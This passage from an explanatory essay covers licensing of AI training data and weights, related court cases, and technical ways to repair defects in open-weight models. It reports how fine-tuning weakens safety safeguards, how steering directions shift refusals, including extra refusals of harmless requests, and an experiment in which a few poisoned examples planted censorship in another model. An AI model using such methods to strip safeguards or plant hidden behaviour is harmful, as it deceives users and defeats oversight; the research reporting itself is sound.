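A licence on weights usually comes from one developer and takes effect when somebody copies, changes or shares them. Training data often has many more owners. A dataset's compilers may hold rights in the selection, while thousands of authors hold the copyright in the texts. The compilers can license only what they own. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, give the example of Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library. It circulated under an MIT label although the copyright owners had granted no rights, and a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

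Most standard data licences impose one or more of these conditions:

| Type | Example | What sets off the condition | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | CC BY | Sharing the work or an adaptation with the public | Credit the author and mark changes |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | Sharing an adaptation with the public | Also use the same or a compatible licence |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Any use that needs permission, including copying | Avoid commercial purposes |
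| Database | Open Database License | Public use of a changed database, or of something made from it | Keep a changed database under the same licence; add a notice to other products |

The first three examples come from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes licences for text, images and other works. Its licences apply only where a user would otherwise need permission under copyright or a similar right. If a country's law lets anyone train on published text, the licence's conditions don't apply to training there. Where the law requires permission, a non-commercial condition is the first to matter, because a company may break it just by copying the data to its own servers.

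Database licences rely partly on a European right, separate from copyright, that protects collections that took substantial investment to make. American law has no equivalent. Someone who corrects street names in a map database and publishes the corrected data must keep it under the Open Database License. The licence's requirements are less clear if that person trains a model on the corrected map. If the weights count only as a product made from the database, a notice is enough.

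Some communities want more control than any of these licences gives them. Mozilla mentions a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. The broadcaster's licence is meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. An outsider who noticed that the model misheard a regional accent would probably need those communities' cooperation to retrain it. This fails the free software movement's four freedoms, but it leaves the speakers, who are most likely to notice the fault, with what they need to repair the model.

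### From a share-alike article to an app

Suppose a company trains a language model partly on Wikipedia and publishes the weights under the MIT licence. The housing charity from the earlier example fine-tunes the model to recognise complaints about damp, and a contractor builds the charity's version into an app for tenants.

The company has to copy the articles to train on them. CC BY-SA allows copying for any purpose, and its duties start only when someone shares the material or an adaptation with the public. The company therefore has no duties to the contributors under the licence yet, even in a country where training needs permission.

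The difficulty begins when the company publishes the weights. If they contain none of the contributors' protected expression, the contributors have no claim. If the model has memorised some articles and can reproduce them, the company has arguably published copies, so it must credit the contributors and keep those passages under CC BY-SA. On a stricter view, the whole model is an adaptation of everything in its training data. Thorsten Glaser came close to this view in his proposal to Debian, which treated a model's output as derived from that data. Under the stricter view, the company would have to put the entire model under CC BY-SA. If it had also trained on text under an incompatible share-alike licence, it could not satisfy both licences and so could not lawfully publish the model.

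Fine-tuning on a few hundred letters won't reliably remove a memorised article, so any duty that applied to the original model probably applies to the charity's version too. The MIT label doesn't protect the charity from claims by Wikipedia's contributors, because the company could license only its own rights. But the share-alike duty would apply only if the charity shared the model with the public.

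The contractor's obligations depend on whether the app runs the model on a server or on the phone. If the app sends tenants' letters to a server, the tenants never receive the weights, and the contributors could object only to an answer that reproduced a protected passage. If the app stores the weights on each phone, the contractor is distributing them and is in the same position as the company. The contractor must then also include the company's MIT notice with the weights, if copyright covers them at all. In either case, the contractor may license the app's own code separately.

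### Whether a model contains copies of its training data

*The Files are in the Computer* (Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorisation for legal purposes. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece from the model. Grimmelmann argues that such a model is itself a copy under copyright law, even if no user ever asks for the text. A model does not memorise everything it learns, and how much it memorises depends on its developer's training choices.

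A German court reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and that both memorising the lyrics and delivering them to users were acts of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The court held that the European exception for text and data mining covered copying lyrics into a training dataset but not training the model itself. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", in a translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), and did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. OpenAI decided to appeal (Preiss and Hersey, 2025, *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*).

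The same Munich judges later ruled against Suno, which offers an AI music generator. According to Conventus Law, they prohibited memorising six compositions in the model and offering the model to the public. If courts apply this reasoning to downloadable weights, someone who uploads a repaired model could be liable for songs it memorised during the original developer's training.

A week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that the picture agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy". Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, reports that the court accepted that something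 intangible can be an infringing "article". But the court found that Stable Diffusion had never contained or stored copies of Getty's works. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* concludes that people may import such a model into the United Kingdom even if its developer trained it on copyrighted works abroad.

Getty obtained permission to appeal and argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. The judge who granted permission mentioned "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

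The Munich and London decisions, which The Decoder presents as opposites, conflict in their reasoning but also rest on different facts. The Munich court found that the model could output particular lyrics, while the London court found no stored copies of the photographs. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this approach, which could accommodate both results, the most likely outcome under current law but unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss.) If they are right, a model could contain a copy of one song but not another, and fine-tuning could change whether it contains a copy of a text by making that text easier or harder to extract.

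The other main American issue is fair use, which can excuse copying without the owner's permission. Courts have accepted this defence for training in cases against Anthropic and Meta. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Meta case with one in which a court rejected the defence for Ross Intelligence, a legal research company whose product arguably competed with the owner of its training material. A developer with a good fair use defence can ignore a share-alike condition while training. The defence doesn't necessarily cover publishing weights that contain copies of the training material, and the court in the Meta case didn't analyse whether weights contain such copies.

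The European Union's Court of Justice may not settle the question soon either. Its first case on generative AI concerns a Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's Gemini chatbot, according to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November, Szpunar (2026) concluded that training does involve reproducing protected works. But he advised the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The Court need not follow his advice.

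### Whether copyright protects the weights

A licence on a model's weights has force under copyright law only if somebody owns a copyright in them. American and European law generally require original expression by a human author. A model's developers choose the data, the architecture and the settings, but a program calculates the weights, and nobody chooses a particular value to express anything. Developers could argue that selecting the training data is creative, like compiling an anthology. The comparison is imperfect because a reader cannot see the developer's selection in the weights the way they can see an editor's selection in an anthology.

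Courts have enforced open licences for ordinary software, whose code copyright clearly covers. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which an American court treated open-source conditions as enforceable under copyright, and a 2024 French appeal in which the telecoms company Orange had to pay substantial damages for violating the GPL.

Without copyright in the weights, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a developer releases a model under terms that forbid medical advice. Anna accepts the terms, downloads the model and republishes it without them. Ben downloads Anna's copy and builds a medical chatbot. The developer could sue Anna for breach of contract but would have little claim against Ben, who never agreed to the terms. If copyright did protect the weights, Ben would need a licence whether or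 not he had seen the terms, and the developer could ask a court to stop him.

The clauses in RAIL licences that pass bans on to later users are vulnerable because a single careless or dishonest user can break the chain of agreements. Jewitt and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are legally more fragile than conditions in the licence itself. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, those conditions lose much of their strength too. That would help someone repairing a model who had never agreed to a ban on changes, but it would also weaken copyleft.

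Legislators can also make developers withdraw licences. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires large developers to revoke the licence of anyone who removes a model's ability to put a hidden mark in its output. GitHub argues that this duty conflicts with free and open-source licensing. Kühn (2026) calls this argument mistaken in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. The dispute matters particularly to people who fork image generators, because a change they make for another reason could disable the mark.

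### Attempts to extend copyleft to models

In March 2026 the FSF announced that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, the biography that tells the story of Stallman's printer. The FSF holds a copyright in the book, which is available under the GNU Free Documentation License. *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (Open Access Tracking Project, 2026) explains that this licence requires derivative works to remain free.

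The announcement followed a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The court ruled that training on the books was fair use but left the downloading for trial, and Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, according to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*. The FSF, which had not sued, wanted Anthropic to give every user the complete model and the materials behind it. In a statement quoted by Slashdot, it said that if it joined such a case and a violation were found, it would "request user freedom as compensation".

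This is a weak legal argument. If training is fair use, Anthropic didn't need the book's licence and so didn't have to meet its conditions. Copyleft duties also usually begin when someone distributes a work, and Anthropic's customers receive answers, not weights. The FSF's wording seems to allow for this, since the FSF says it would seek freedom in a dispute and doesn't claim that the licence already covers the model. A settlement can include terms that no court would order, but Anthropic would have little reason to give up its models over one book.

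Other authors have tried to write their own copyleft terms for models. The documentation for Remind, a calendar program under version 2 of the GPL, forbids people to train a model on its source code unless they release all the model's output under the same licence. *Is it free software?*, a comment on LWN by rfontana (2026), suggests that this condition probably creates a different licence from the ordinary GPL and may make the program's licence nonfree. The condition would also do little to help someone fix a faulty model, because it would make the model's output free to copy but wouldn't require anyone to release the weights.

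A developer can instead put the weights themselves under a copyleft licence, but few do. In the 2025 audit described below, 3,898 (0.6 per cent) of about 605,000 models with a licence label were under strong copyleft licences. For a fine-tuned model, the source that the GPL requires could be only the new weights, or could also include the training examples and scripts. A copyleft licence designed for models could name these materials, which would give the next person repairing the model much more to work with than the MIT licence does. But it could bind people who had not agreed to it only if copyright protected the weights.

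### Three audits of licence labels

Researchers led by James Jewitt at Queen's University in Canada have measured what happens to licence terms in practice. For their first study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), they collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. They searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of about 9,000 popular models, then analysed the code to confirm that 136,375 projects loaded a model and did not just mention one in a comment. For every link between these datasets, models and projects, they checked the licences at both ends against a table of which licences are compatible.

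The researchers found licence conflicts in 17.5 per cent of 79,667 links from a dataset to a model, and in 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links from a model to an application. In 85 per cent of the model-to-application conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, such as RAIL, and the application had a permissive one.

These figures depend heavily on the compatibility table. With the European Commission's table, which the researchers say misses the terms of machine learning licences, the 35.5 per cent falls to 3.2 per cent. Their own table requires an application to include the model licence's terms even if the application's code is under another licence. That is a fair reading of RAIL for developers who distribute the model with their application. But a program can instead download the model from Hugging Face when it starts, and its author may put the program under MIT without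 claiming that MIT covers the weights. The study therefore shows that the bans seldom appear where an application's users would see them, but not that a third of the links break a licence.

In a February 2026 paper, Jewitt and colleagues examined whether models with permissive licence labels came with the documents those licences require. They traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application, and selected the 28,724 in which all three had a permissive label (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). They used a scanner to check for at least 90 per cent of the licence text and for a copyright notice.

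| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Full licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Well-known organisations did no better. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both documents. Of 2,104 links from a properly documented model to an application, only 121 kept the model's notice. The researchers suggest that the websites encourage different practices, because GitHub projects conventionally include a licence file, whereas Hugging Face asks developers to put a label in the model's description.

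In July 2026 Jewitt and colleagues traced licence labels through 232,270 chains and found that 62.3 per cent included at least one dataset, model or application with no identifiable licence. In the remaining chains, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1 per cent of the time, but share-alike terms survived in only 739 of 15,678 cases, or 4.7 per cent. Wikipedia's text carries both a share-alike and a copyleft licence, and 86 of the 4,849 chains that began with it kept both. StarCoder, a BigCode model, has a RAIL licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had an identifiable licence did not carry the RAIL label.

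The researchers call this "license laundering", which implies that the conditions should have continued to apply. But if a model contains no protected part of Wikipedia, its developer may choose a permissive licence without breaking any duty to the contributors. The study tracks licence labels, so it cannot settle that legal question. It also covers only models whose developers declared their training data, a group that the February paper put at 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face.

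### Forking a model with a missing or wrong label

A missing licence text is usually the easiest problem to fix. If a model's actual owner has labelled it MIT, the label is good evidence that the owner meant to grant those rights. The repairer can ask the owner to add the text and a copyright notice, and can include the standard text with the fork. Jewitt and his colleagues warn that use without the required documents may fall outside the licence, though they aren't lawyers and don't claim to decide individual cases.

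A model with no licence is riskier, because the owner keeps any rights that copyright gives them. Anyone who wants to publish a repaired version should ask the owner first. Many such gaps come from a few widely used datasets. In the July study, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases where an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a definite licence. A few rights holders could therefore remove much of the uncertainty by stating their terms.

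A wrong licence label can be hard to detect. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache 2.0, and 1,656 applications in the July study used it. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. Someone who relies on the label when repairing the model may still infringe copyright, because the publisher cannot use Apache 2.0 to grant rights it never had, and good faith is not generally a defence.

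Before publishing a fork, a careful developer would read the model's licence, check the terms of any base model it was built on, and look up the declared training data. Only about 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face name a base model, so these checks often can't be completed. Publishing only the changes to the weights may reduce the risk of breaching a licence, because users then download the original from its own developer and receive its licence there. But nobody can yet be sure that a file of changes is free of the original's conditions.

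## Whether a defect can be repaired from the weights alone

If people licensed to change a model have only its weights and the files released with them, their chances of repairing a defect depend mostly on where it lies. A competent user can correct defects in those files. Further training usually corrects a single fact or a narrow habit, though the old answer may come back when someone words the question differently. Political censorship, memorised text and hidden triggers are harder to remove, largely because repairers can't easily tell whether a defect has gone or whether their tests merely fail to reveal it.

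### Faults in the files around the weights

In January 2025 Microsoft released the 14 billion weights of its language model Phi-4. Daniel and Michael Han, brothers whose company Unsloth makes fine-tuning software, soon found faults in the accompanying files. A program that runs a language model stops when the model produces a particular end token, and Phi-4's settings named the wrong one. The settings also used the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short training examples to equal length. Fine-tuning programs ignore padding, so they could also ignore the end markers, and the resulting model might never learn to stop. The chat template also opened a new assistant turn after every conversation, even when the program hadn't requested one. Microsoft added the corrections to its own release.

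The brothers had already examined Google's Gemma in March 2024. They compared several programs for running it and reported eight errors. One program in a widely used Hugging Face library calculated each token's position in 16-bit numbers, which cannot represent every large whole number exactly. Near the end of an 8,000-token text, several neighbouring positions were all rounded to 8,192, which made the order of the words less clear. Hugging Face corrected the program.

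These repairs were much like the one to the tax program, because the Hans could read the faulty files, point to the faulty lines and check the result against a working version. The repairs needed no training data and changed no weights, so someone whose model rambles or answers oddly should check the template and settings before training anything.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

When the fault is in the weights, most people repair it by fine-tuning, which uses the same training rule as pretraining. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the program also has to store the direction and size of each adjustment.

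Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, is much cheaper. A model keeps its weights in tables called matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The program therefore trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 per cent of the number in W. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

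The repairer can add BA to W permanently, or publish A and B as a small separate file called an adapter. Other users can attach the adapter to their own copy of the model and remove it if it causes trouble. In exchange for the saving, the correction can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions. That is plenty for teaching the housing charity's model to recognise complaints about damp, but may be too few for a repair that involves many unrelated changes.

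### Editing weights and steering activations

Model editing aims at smaller targets. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron responds to the text so far with a number, its activation, and multiplies this by a fixed list of weights, its output vector. The layer adds up the results:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here a₁ is the activation of the first neuron and v₁ is its output vector. Many editing methods look for the neurons that contribute most to a wrong answer and calculate new output vectors for them.

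Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The repairer might average the activations separately for requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction, v. The program that runs the model then replaces the activations h in some layers with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Because this correction is in the program, people who download only the weights don't get it.

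Programmers normally repair the line of code that causes a fault. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same approach works for neurons. They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to a wrong answer, then by how much of the correction each would carry in a calculated patch. Of all the neurons at the top of either ranking, only 15 to 20 per cent were at the top of both. Finding the neurons that contribute most to an error therefore helps less with the repair than finding the faulty line does in ordinary software.

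### Three tests of a repair

A repair has to work, it has to hold when the user rewords the question, and it has to leave other behaviour alone. Researchers call these properties reliability, generalisation and locality. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REPAIR*, give examples of edits by earlier methods that failed each test:

| Test | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The model gives the new answer to the edited question | Asked which family the genus *Platypatrobus* belongs to, the model answered "Arctiuc" instead of the intended "Arctiinae" |
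| Generalisation | It gives the new answer when someone rewords the question | It answered "Yemen" |
| Locality | Its answers to unrelated questions stay the same | After an edit about an athletics competition, it gave that edit's answer, "2006", to a question about a television series |

Wang and colleagues combine the scores by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so that a very low score on one test greatly lowers the result. A method that scores 1 on two tests and 0.12 on the other gets 0.49, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.71.

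The tests check whether the model gives the answer the editor wanted, which may be false. *Platypatrobus* is a ground beetle and the Arctiinae are moths, so a successful edit placing one in the other would have taught the model an error. The locality test checks only that unrelated answers stay the same, so a model can pass while keeping errors it already had. Anyone repairing a model still has to find out which answers are true.

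### Correcting facts with fine-tuning

Researchers who edit models had long dismissed fine-tuning because it seemed to make a model forget earlier corrections. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that the problem was how researchers had been running it. They typically trained a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next. In an experiment with 1,000 facts in five batches, a model trained this way answered only 51 per cent of the first batch correctly after finishing the last. When Yang and colleagues instead went through the whole set several times, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the model ended up answering 97 to 99 per cent of every batch correctly.

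They then limited the training to one layer, or part of one, and made 3,000 corrections to each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Across three sets of facts, the corrected models gave the intended answer about 99 per cent of the time. Their scores for general ability fell by less than four points at worst. Six specialised editing methods were less successful at making lasting corrections. One, AlphaEdit, succeeded 64.5 per cent of the time on a Llama model but only 3.3 per cent on a Mistral model with the same facts.

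Changing the wording of the prompt made the corrections fail much more often. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased the questions, the models gave the corrected answer 50 to 76 per cent of the time. When they put irrelevant text before a question, the rate fell to between 12 and 40 per cent. The training had used only one question and answer for each fact, and adding more varied examples improved the results.

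The method also works at a larger scale. After 100,000 corrections to a model with 72 billion weights, 99.8 per cent of the corrections worked on the original question and 57.6 per cent worked on a reworded one. The model's score for general ability fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

This only partly helps the schoolteacher whom a model falsely accuses of theft. A repairer could almost certainly stop the model from repeating the accusation in reply to one question, but her neighbours will word their questions differently. The repairer would need to train the model on many different questions and then test it on others.

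### Repairing outdated code

Models that write code can rely on outdated information about software libraries. When a library's developers remove an option, a model trained before the change keeps using it, and the code fails. Gu and colleagues tried to repair three models with between 1 and 9 billion weights, using 622 Python and 708 Rust programming tasks affected by such changes. For each task, they gave the repair method a description of the change and one correct solution. They then gave the repaired model the original task without the description and ran the code it wrote.

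Before repair, the models passed 20.1 per cent of the tasks on average. The researchers' own method, ASTRA, raised this to 66.7 per cent, compared with 48.4 per cent for the best alternative. Low-rank adaptation reached about 36 per cent, but with only ten training steps on one example. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a fuller run might have done better.

ASTRA compares the model's answer with the correct solution token by token and calculates one change to the output vectors that fixes all the wrong tokens together. Correcting them one at a time lowered the score by 34.2 percentage points on a third of the tasks, because the tokens depend on many of the same neurons and each correction disturbed the earlier ones. The method also fits the repair to four wordings of the task, which may be why it did slightly better when the researchers tested it on a wording not used in the repair.

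A repair took 2.7 seconds on average and changed less than 1 per cent of the relevant neurons. It hardly affected unrelated code on the two larger models, but on the smallest one a standard measure of similarity to the correct code fell by about 4 per cent. The researchers suggest that developers use such repairs as temporary fixes until they next retrain the model.

Each task was repaired separately, starting from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether one model could take all 1,330 repairs. A third of the repaired models still wrote code that failed. This kind of defect is unusually convenient to repair because the repairer can run the code to check whether it works.

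### Side effects on nearby requests

The same convenience is missing when the defect is that a model helps with something dangerous. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which eight open-weight models had given usable answers to harmful requests. They tried to correct 50 cases in each of four models with four steering methods. For every case, they tested the original request, 19 variants of it, and 10 harmless requests that resembled it in wording or structure. If the original asked for help with a fraud, for example, a harmless request might ask how banks detect one.

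The results for Llama 3.1, in the version with 8 billion weights, were these:

| Steering method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in general knowledge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |

CAST, which pushes the model towards refusal only when a request looks harmful, barely changed the model's score on a standard knowledge exam. But it made the model refuse 26.3 percentage points more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the kind a nurse might make when asking which doses are dangerous. A repairer who checked only the exam would have missed the extra refusals.

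Some combinations of method and model did better. On a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful requests from 40.1 to 92.5 per cent and still let through 94.2 per cent of the harmless requests that resembled them, but the model's general knowledge score fell by nearly five points. Side effects varied so much between models that a repairer can't assume a method that worked on one will work on another.

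### Safeguards lost through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards against misuse even when the training examples have nothing to do with safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested 14 small public models from the Llama and Qwen families on 12,538 prompts. They scored the models on safety, assistance with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability, and compared each derivative with the developer's own instruction-following version.

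The eight Llama derivatives scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the original. They lost 4.9 points on safety and 9.5 on general ability, so fine-tuning a small model can harm more than its safeguards. The results varied widely, and two derivatives did better overall than the original. One of the worst was the Llama model from before Meta had trained it to follow instructions, which no one would expect to be safe.

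Han and Takahashi then calculated a direction associated with safe behaviour from the original model and turned it into a tiny adapter that fits its derivatives without further training. The adapter recovered about 55 per cent of the overall loss in the Llama family and 36 per cent in the Qwen family. The Llama derivatives ended up safer than the original, while the Qwen derivatives showed a sharper trade-off between resisting misuse and remaining useful. The researchers don't claim that the adapter would withstand a deliberate attack, and its owner can detach it.

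A charity that has fine-tuned its model to sort letters could still use such an adapter as a cheap second repair, as long as it then repeats its own tests on the letters.

### Repairs chosen by another AI model

Maffulli hopes that AI assistants will supply the skill users lack, but for models this depends on whether an assistant can work on weights. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged five small models and had a language model try to repair them in 20 sessions. It looked at the damaged model's answers and at statistics about its weights, then tried several ready-made mathematical operations before choosing one. The test was to complete simple contrasts between adjectives such as "cold" and "hot".

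In the hardest case, with damage to two kinds of weights, the editor raised average accuracy from 24.9 to 71.3 per cent. A fixed script with the same operations did exactly as well. On another fault, in the model Pythia, the editor reached 65.6 per cent and a single fixed rule reached 66.2, while an automatic search made no progress. The gains therefore came mostly from the operations, which people had designed for the kind of damage they had caused. Real defects don't come with operations designed to fix them, and on undamaged models the script produced only small gains or losses.

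The paper also explains why a model can work again without returning to its original weights. Suppose a column of weights was (1, 2) and the damage added (3, 0), making it (4, 2). Subtracting the damage restores (1, 2). A repairer who doesn't know the original may instead remove everything in the damaged direction and get (0, 2). This removes the fault along with a small part of the original model, which may matter for something nobody tested.

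### How Perplexity and Microsoft retrained DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, in January 2025. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but R1 usually skipped this step on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not reject on safety grounds. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3 per cent of them and refused the rest outright. The censorship remained when R1 ran on a user's own computer, so changing hosts did not remove it, but the MIT licence let anyone try to train it out.

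Perplexity, an American AI search company, announced its version, R1-1776, on 18 February 2025, in a post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. The name refers to the year of American independence. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party was known to censor. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier to recognise these topics and used it to find questions about them from its own users. It kept only the questions that users had given explicit permission to use, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. The resulting dataset contained 40,000 prompts.

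The censorship had affected more than history questions. eWeek reports that Perplexity asked both models how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial forecast, while R1-1776 discussed possible export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

Perplexity's download page for *R1 1776* reports a test of the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how often the model evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer. Perplexity concluded that the model was fully uncensored and reasoned as well as the original.

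Microsoft released its own version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. To make the model answer the blocked questions and better resist harmful requests, Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported bias and 110,000 safety examples from the public training data of Tulu 3, an Ai2 model. By Microsoft's own measurements, MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 per cent of prompts on blocked topics, about as many as R1-1776, and scored better than R1-1776 on safety. Perplexity and Microsoft disagreed somewhat about what was wrong with the original weights, and the licence let each company publish its own modified version.

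Naseh and colleagues considered retraining a model of this size too expensive for academic researchers. Two companies with ample computing power made both repairs.

### Whether R1-1776 gave accurate answers

Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 prompts to R1-1776 through Perplexity's online service and found no stock answers or refusals, so the repair had worked in the narrow sense that the model would answer.

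They then compared R1-1776's accuracy with the original's on 600 of the prompts, after finding a way to make the original model answer them. Two OpenAI models, used as judges, rated the original's answer more accurate in 62.5 and 58.2 per cent of cases. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident, as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08.

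These percentages measure preferences between two answers, not how often either model was wrong. AI judges also make mistakes, and most users of the original model would have got no useful answer to compare. Still, the result suggests that training a model to speak freely doesn't teach it the facts. Someone asking about Qin would have got a confident error instead of an evasion, and an evasion is easier to notice.

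The reasoning benchmarks Perplexity relied on couldn't have revealed this, and they don't reveal censorship either. In a separate experiment, Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary training examples for another model. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and to some on other Chinese topics, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. A team that trains a model on another model's answers could pass on such a defect without noticing.

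### Refusals that returned after quantisation

Perplexity also released a smaller R1-1776 with 70 billion weights. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) audited it with a program that collects topics a model might refuse, rather than using a fixed list of questions. The program tests several requests on each topic and counts the topic as refused if the model declines at least half of them.

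To see how much such an audit misses, the researchers first ran it on a version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion weights, whose public training data covers 36 topics that the model learned to refuse. The program found 83 per cent of them, and asking the model what it refused found 77 per cent. Most of what both missed was innocuous, such as requests to share a dream. On DeepSeek's model, asking directly found none of the politically sensitive refusals that the program found. The researchers could check their program against a known answer only because Tulu 3's safety data was public.

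When quantised to 8 bits, the smaller R1-1776 refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, none of which it refused at full precision. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Perplexity's online service. One of the company's engineers confirmed that the service was running a quantised version, although Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

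Rounding can erase a small change to a weight. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.5 and an 8-bit format divides the range from 0 to 0.5 into 127 steps of about 0.00394 each. Fine-tuning has moved one weight from 0.1000 to 0.0990. The old value is 25.4 steps and the new one is 25.1, so the program stores both as 25 and the correction to that weight is lost. Larger changes would survive, as would some small ones that crossed a rounding boundary. Rager and colleagues did not establish that this happened to R1-1776.

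The audit looked for refusals, which made up only 2.7 per cent of the censorship that Naseh and colleagues had recorded in the original R1, so it could have missed stock answers that sounded cooperative. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight model released by DeepSeek itself refused a long list of Chinese political topics, while Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15 per cent of their 10,030 prompts to the same model. The two groups tested in different ways, and perhaps at different precision, so a clean result from one test is weak evidence that a model is free of censorship.

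### Memorised text

Repairing a model that has memorised a private letter or a chapter of a novel means stopping it from giving an answer rather than teaching it a correct one. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, searched the public training data of OLMo-7B, an earlier Ai2 model, for passages that the model would continue almost word for word when given their opening. It did so for 634 of 6,831 candidates.

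The researchers changed the output vectors of a few neurons for each passage, in at most five updates, to make the memorised words less likely. They then gave the model the opening of the passage and generated 21 continuations in several ways. In 24.45 per cent of cases, at least one was still very close to the original passage. The closest earlier method left 32.02 per cent recoverable and needed about 75 times as many updates.

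Hakimi and colleagues claim only to suppress a passage after a known opening, not to remove it from the model. Another opening might still bring it out. Grimmelmann's definition of a copy depends on whether someone can reconstruct the text, so a repaired model might still contain one, and a publisher who relied on the edit in court would be taking a chance. Memorised passages are also harder to find in a model whose training data is secret. The researchers tested Llama 2 with a substitute collection of text, which could show that the model reproduced a passage but not that the passage came from its training data.

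### Hidden triggers

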